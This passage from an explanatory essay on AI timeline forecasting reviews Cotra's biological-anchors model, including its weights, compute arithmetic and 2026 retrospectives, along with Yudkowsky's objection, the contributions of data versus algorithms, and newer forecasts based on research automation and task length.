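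A better starting model helped even more. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, overtook the 8-billion-weight model using a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute, so pretraining a larger model can reduce the compute needed later. The test problems resembled the training problems, so these results provide little evidence about Amodei's other claim, that reinforcement learning generalizes to tasks outside training. However, the models also improved on the AIME 2024 contest.

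Several researchers have tried to find the best way to divide compute between the stages. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with extra training on text just before it by converting the compute of both into tokens of ordinary training. In the imaginary ledger, a rollout token takes 8 FLOP per weight and a pretraining token takes 6, so the 10¹³ rollout tokens take as much compute as 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens of text. This conversion puts all the compute on one scale, regardless of what the model learns from each kind of token.

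*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) derives the best division of compute among training stages for a very simple network. Pretraining gets the largest share. As the budget grows, the best share for reinforcement learning first rises and then falls, partly because training on worked solutions is a better way to get past the slow early stage of reinforcement learning. This result may not hold for a large language model, but it is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning's share will keep growing.

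Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* also points out that different kinds of training provide different amounts of capability for the same compute, so a single threshold is a poor guide to what a model can do. Wilhelm recommends that researchers report the total compute and how it is divided among model size, generating attempts, learning from them and feedback. For the imaginary model, this breakdown would distinguish the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning from the same amount of extra pretraining, which would train the model on 13 trillion more tokens of text but give it no practice at solving problems by itself.

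## What follows for forecasts based on the anchors

Cotra gave each anchor a probability and combined them into a single forecast, in which transformative AI is as likely as not by about 2050. She gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent, so removing it would change the forecast little. Human text matters more through its effect on how much slow feedback a model needs and how quickly developers improve at training.

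### How the weights become a date

The weights below come from the blogger Scott Alexander's summary, *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). Epoch AI reverses the weights for the short and long horizons. Cotra also assumed that better algorithms would steadily reduce each requirement, up to a limit.

| Anchor | Weight | Median with 2020 algorithms, FLOP | Time to halve | Largest total reduction |
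|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Short-horizon network | 20% | 10³¹ | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 10% | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Medium-horizon network | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Long-horizon network | 15% | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For any year t, the forecast is

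P(affordable by t) = Σ weight × P(requirement in year t ≤ compute a project can buy in year t).

Cotra supposed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that the price would halve every 2.5 years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. If that GDP starts at $20 trillion and grows by 3 percent a year, the limit in 2050 is about $490 billion, which buys

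(4.9 × 10¹¹ dollars) × (10¹⁷ × 2¹² FLOP per dollar) ≈ 2 × 10³² FLOP.

By then, better algorithms would have cut the medium-horizon median to around 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which a project could afford. It could also afford the lifetime, short-horizon and genome medians, but not the long-horizon or evolution medians. The four affordable anchors have 65 percent of the weight, but each anchor's distribution extends well above its median. Cotra's full calculation gives a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100.

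Ajeya Cotra adds the anchors' probabilities because the anchors are rival answers to the same question, so the lifetime and evolution anchors, for example, can't both be right. The economist David Roodman suggested requiring the anchors to agree, which would mean multiplying their distributions. Commenters on *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* object that multiplying makes sense only for separate pieces of evidence about one quantity.

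How much the forecast moves depends on which settings one changes. When Alexander altered the weights, cut the spending limit to 0.1 percent of GDP and used different trends for prices and algorithms, the median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. But Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, remembers adjusting each setting to his own views and getting about 2030. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is 2 percent with Cotra's conservative settings, 18 percent with her best guess and 45 percent with her aggressive settings.

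### How the forecast fared

In 2026, Alexander revisited the forecast in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. He compares actual and expected growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a base year. It grew about 10.7-fold a year, while he says Cotra expected 3.6-fold. Over five years, those rates compound to factors of about 140,000 and 600.

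Cotra's forecast was wrong mainly because it underestimated algorithmic progress. She expected total growth of 3.6-fold a year, with about 1.3-fold coming from algorithms, which leaves 2.8-fold for physical training compute. Physical compute actually grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithms became 3.0 times as efficient each year. On these figures, algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. Much of the rest comes from longer training runs, which she didn't model.

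Cotra relied mostly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because a transformative model seemed a harder target to optimize for. Even the unadjusted halving time means that efficiency improves only about 1.7-fold a year. Alexander explains that the 2012 program was an easy target by then, and that efficiency improves faster on tasks at the edge of what AI can do. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of her model.

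Alexander takes his comparison from Crox (2025), *The Takeoff Speeds Model Predicts We May Be Entering Crunch Time*, which updates a 2023 model by Tom Davidson, a researcher who extended Cotra's work. Crox's own figures are about 12-fold measured and 2.5-fold expected in Davidson's model, so the expected figure was too low, though it is uncertain by how much.

Alexander also says that correcting the algorithms alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations, and that Davidson's model gives 2030 with the measured growth rates. But the new growth rates moved Crox's date for full automation of the economy only from 2040 to late 2034, about half of the total correction. Crox reached about 2030 by also lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, because existing systems could already do some AI research tasks.

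In *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, one reader doubts that a single bad number explains the miss. The reader suggests that social pressure favored a respectable date, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else to keep it. When she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that she had used the only study of its kind. Her motives are hard to test, but the 2022 revision shows that other parts of the model could be adjusted.

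Cotra's forecast date for transformative AI could still be right. She gave transformative AI only about an 8 percent chance of arriving before 2030, and it hadn't arrived by 2026. Alexander's view that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible depends on newer forecasts, which could also be wrong. So far, only the inputs to Cotra's forecast can be checked against what has happened.

### Yudkowsky's objection

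In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejects the whole method. He begins with Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, when supercomputers would match his estimate of the brain's speed. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but strong AI didn't follow.

According to Yudkowsky, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing a mind requires at each level of that knowledge. Forecasters have a good graph only for the first. Knowing how much of a resource the brain uses doesn't tell them the other two. He points out that the brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year in which computers could draw 20 watts.

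Cotra's model accounts for better algorithms by steadily lowering the compute required over time. Yudkowsky replies that algorithmic progress doesn't work that way. If algorithms had become 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, he argues, the methods of 2006 should match any AI of 2021 when given 50 times the computing power, and he thinks they plainly couldn't.

Chess provides some evidence on this point. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Cotra, compared the 1995 computer chess champion with modern programs. Modern algorithms could have won that championship with about 50 times less computing. But to reach the standard of 2015, the old algorithms would have needed far more than 50 times as much computing as modern ones, because extra computing improved them so little. A multiplier measured on an old goal can therefore badly understate progress toward a new one.

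A new method could in principle need more computing than expected, as deep learning needed more than Moravec had imagined. Yudkowsky nevertheless thought Cotra's dates were too late. He thought the right comparison for training was somewhere between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and childhood, in which a capable learner gets as much as it can from experience. He expected new methods to make training less like evolution and more like childhood, which would reduce the computing it needs.

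He was right that knowledge of algorithms was the weak part of the forecast, and so far he seems right about the direction of the error. But his argument implied that a model built before the 2050s would probably come from a route Cotra hadn't imagined, and Alexander thinks no such route had appeared by 2026. Large networks trained by gradient descent kept improving as Cotra had assumed, and Alexander considers the reasoning models of 2024 too small a change to count as one.

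That may understate the change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on a combined index of benchmarks rose 90 percent faster after April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models. A later Epoch AI analysis puts the growth at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that don't reason at length. This is a large jump from a new training stage, though that stage builds on pretrained models.

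### Better data or better algorithms

Forecasters usually call the yearly gain in efficiency "algorithmic progress," but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) points out that part of it comes from better data. If models inherit what evolution and culture produced through human text, some of that progress comes from using the inheritance better.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the two. From each year between 2019 and 2025, they took a public collection of text and a published model recipe, which included the network's design and the procedure for updating its weights. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from pages linked on Reddit to a heavily filtered selection from the wider web. Patel and Han trained small models on combinations of recipes and collections, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored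 them on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and the newer recipe reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the gains seem to overlap when measured in compute, even though their effects on the test scores were mostly additive.

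The experiment used less than a ten-thousandth of GPT-3's training compute, and the balance may differ in large models, which have more capacity to spare for bad text. Many improvements to training recipes also make it possible to train models at sizes where older methods would fail, a benefit that such a small experiment can't measure. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that many past improvements saved a larger share of compute at larger scales.

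The result still matters for the anchors, because a better selection of human writing does nothing for a learner that doesn't use human writing. Suppose data's share of the gain, about 65 percent on a logarithmic scale, also applied to the measured 3.0-fold a year. Better recipes alone would then give

3.0^0.35 ≈ 1.5-fold a year,

and effective compute for a learner without text would grow about 5-fold a year, not 10.7-fold.

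Gains from data are also limited. Most of the collections Patel and Han used are selections from the same web archive, and developers can filter a fixed archive only so well. Text written by models might extend the supply, but Patel and Han didn't test it. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) predicts that developers may turn to real changes in algorithms as easy gains from data run out. AI systems could also speed up data work, since choosing between two collections mostly means training on both and comparing the results.

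### Three conditions for the anchors

Cotra's mixture combines several views of what human text can do. Separating them changes which anchors are relevant.

| If this is true | Anchors that inform the estimate | Anchors that become irrelevant | Rough requirement with 2020 algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning suffices | The three neural-network anchors | Genome and evolution | 4 × 10³¹ to 10³⁴ FLOP |
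| They suffice only with a new learning algorithm | Lifetime, plus the search for the algorithm | The neural-network anchors; evolution, except as a distant bound | 10²⁸ FLOP for training; unknown for the search |
| Human text gives no lasting advantage | Genome, long-horizon network and evolution | Lifetime and short-horizon network | About 10³⁸ FLOP |

If imitation plus reinforcement learning suffices, developers don't need to search for a learner, so the genome and evolution anchors no longer apply. If the three neural-network anchors keep their relative weights, the median compute estimate is around 10³⁴ FLOP, a little below the medium-horizon anchor's median.

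That is probably too high, because those anchors apply one feedback time to the whole of training. Suppose that pretraining, with its immediate feedback, teaches most of what a model needs, and that only a thousandth of the medium-horizon anchor's examples require hours of feedback. The total is then

10³¹ + (3 × 10³⁴ / 1,000) = 4 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The fraction is invented, but it shows how much a hybrid pipeline could save.

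Alexander argues that the anchor based on seconds is ruled out because models can now complete tasks that take people hours. But Cotra's horizon concerns feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a model can do afterwards. If models trained mostly on immediate feedback can do hours of work, that is evidence for a short horizon.

**If a new learning algorithm is needed,** the lifetime anchor is the relevant one, because it assumes that engineers have an algorithm about as good as a baby's. Training would already be affordable, so the date would depend on when somebody found the algorithm. Byrnes's view of the brain fits this case, as does Patel's complaint that models need too many examples for each new skill.

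Compute affects that date only indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas, and nobody knows how many they would have to test. Yudkowsky's objection is strongest here, because a graph of computing power is little help in predicting when people will have an idea.

**Human text gives no lasting advantage.** In this case, text speeds up a model's early learning, but the model must acquire the decisive abilities through long experience. The lifetime anchor no longer applies, because it assumes a baby's priors, and immediate feedback on text no longer helps. Keeping Cotra's relative weights for the genome, long-horizon and evolution anchors puts the median at about 10³⁸ FLOP.

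Even under this condition, the evolution anchor is only the extreme case, because engineers would still design the learning algorithm. If someone gives the condition a 10 percent probability and the evolution anchor keeps its share of the three weights, the anchor gets about 3 percent of the weight in the whole forecast.

### How far away 10⁴¹ FLOP is

Starting from the estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 4 in 2025, the number of years to the evolution anchor is

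log₁₀(10⁴¹ / (5 × 10²⁶)) / log₁₀(yearly growth) = 14.3 / log₁₀(yearly growth).

This gives 25.7 years at 3.6-fold growth a year, or about 2051, and 13.9 years at 10.7-fold growth, or about 2039. The last column below also counts the improvement in algorithms between 2020 and 2025.

| Requirement, FLOP | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold | Years at 10.7-fold, with 2020 as the base year |
|---|---|---|---|
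| 4 × 10³¹ | 8.8 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 10³⁴ | 13.1 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| 10³⁸ | 20.3 | 11.0 | 8.7 |
| 10⁴¹ | 25.7 | 13.9 | 11.6 |

The base year matters because Cotra states her requirements in FLOP used with 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was worth

3⁵ × (5 × 10²⁶) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

in 2020 terms. Davidson and Crox use 2022 as their base, which makes the same run worth 1.4 × 10²⁸. Anyone who compares that figure with Cotra's anchors makes the run look nine times too small, an error of about a year at the faster rate.

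In 2020 terms, Grok 4's training compute was more than ten times the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP, but the model wasn't transformative. If that anchor is right, developers lack something other than compute.

Neither rate can continue long enough to reach 10⁴¹. At the faster rate, the physical compute for a single run would have to grow about 50-million-fold in 14 years, to nearly 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. Crox estimates that energy supplies could become a serious constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP, data at 10³⁰ and communication between chips at 10³¹. Growth of 3.6-fold a year from Grok 4 would reach the energy constraint in about four years. Crox also expects the largest companies to need hundreds of billions of dollars each for their data centers soon after 2030.

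The slower rate assumes less algorithmic progress, so it requires even more growth in physical compute over its 26 years and ends with a training run of about 10³⁸ FLOP. This makes it no safer an assumption than the faster rate. Cotra never extended a constant rate this far, because she limited spending, prices and algorithmic progress.

Estimates of the algorithmic part also vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three of roughly 3-fold to 4-fold a year. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* argues for a far higher figure, but a critic replies that this figure depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models match them with much less compute, which isn't the same as an advance at the frontier.

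Growth in effective compute could also speed up. In Crox's version of Davidson's model, effective compute jumps by about ten orders of magnitude in 2028 and 2029 as AI systems take over research. But most of that jump comes after AI can do nearly all the research, so it can't explain how developers would reach a transformative model.

### What later models use in place of the anchors

Davidson's 2023 model keeps a total training requirement, as Cotra's does, but also covers the progress toward it. Its main quantity is the gap in effective compute between AI that could do 20 percent of the economy's tasks and AI that could do all of them. His central estimate is four orders of magnitude. Partly automated research speeds up progress across this gap. Biology still plays a minor part, since one of the seven considerations behind the gap estimate is how animals' behavior changes with brain size.

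Crox bases the requirement on existing systems instead. He estimates that AI from late 2024, trained with about 10²⁷ FLOP in 2022 terms, could do 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. With Davidson's gaps, full automation would then require 2 × 10³² FLOP. The starting point doesn't depend on a brain or genome, but the 2.5 percent is a guess. Crox considers anything from 1 to 10 percent reasonable, and his scenarios run from 2026 to 2035.

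The AI Futures Project relies more on the length of tasks that AI can complete, which the research group METR measures by how long the tasks take skilled people. The project's 2025 forecast extends the trend in task length to the point where AI could take over much of AI research, and includes a speedup in progress as AI helps with the work. Alexander, who worked on the project's 2025 scenario, reports that the team estimated the necessary task length at between a few weeks and a few months.

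In early 2026 Alexander described AI as about even with people on six-hour tasks, with the length doubling every five months. A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it takes

log₂(167 / 6) × 5 months ≈ 24 months.

For three working months, it takes 32 months. In April 2026, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, which shortens the first figure to between 19 and 22 months.

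This approach measures what AI systems do, so it includes whatever they gained from human text, reinforcement learning or better algorithms. Forecasters don't have to settle which biological process pretraining resembles, but they still have to choose the required task length, and a tenfold error in it moves the forecast date by 17 months at Alexander's rate. In May 2026 METR said that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, well short of the weeks or months that the forecast depends on.
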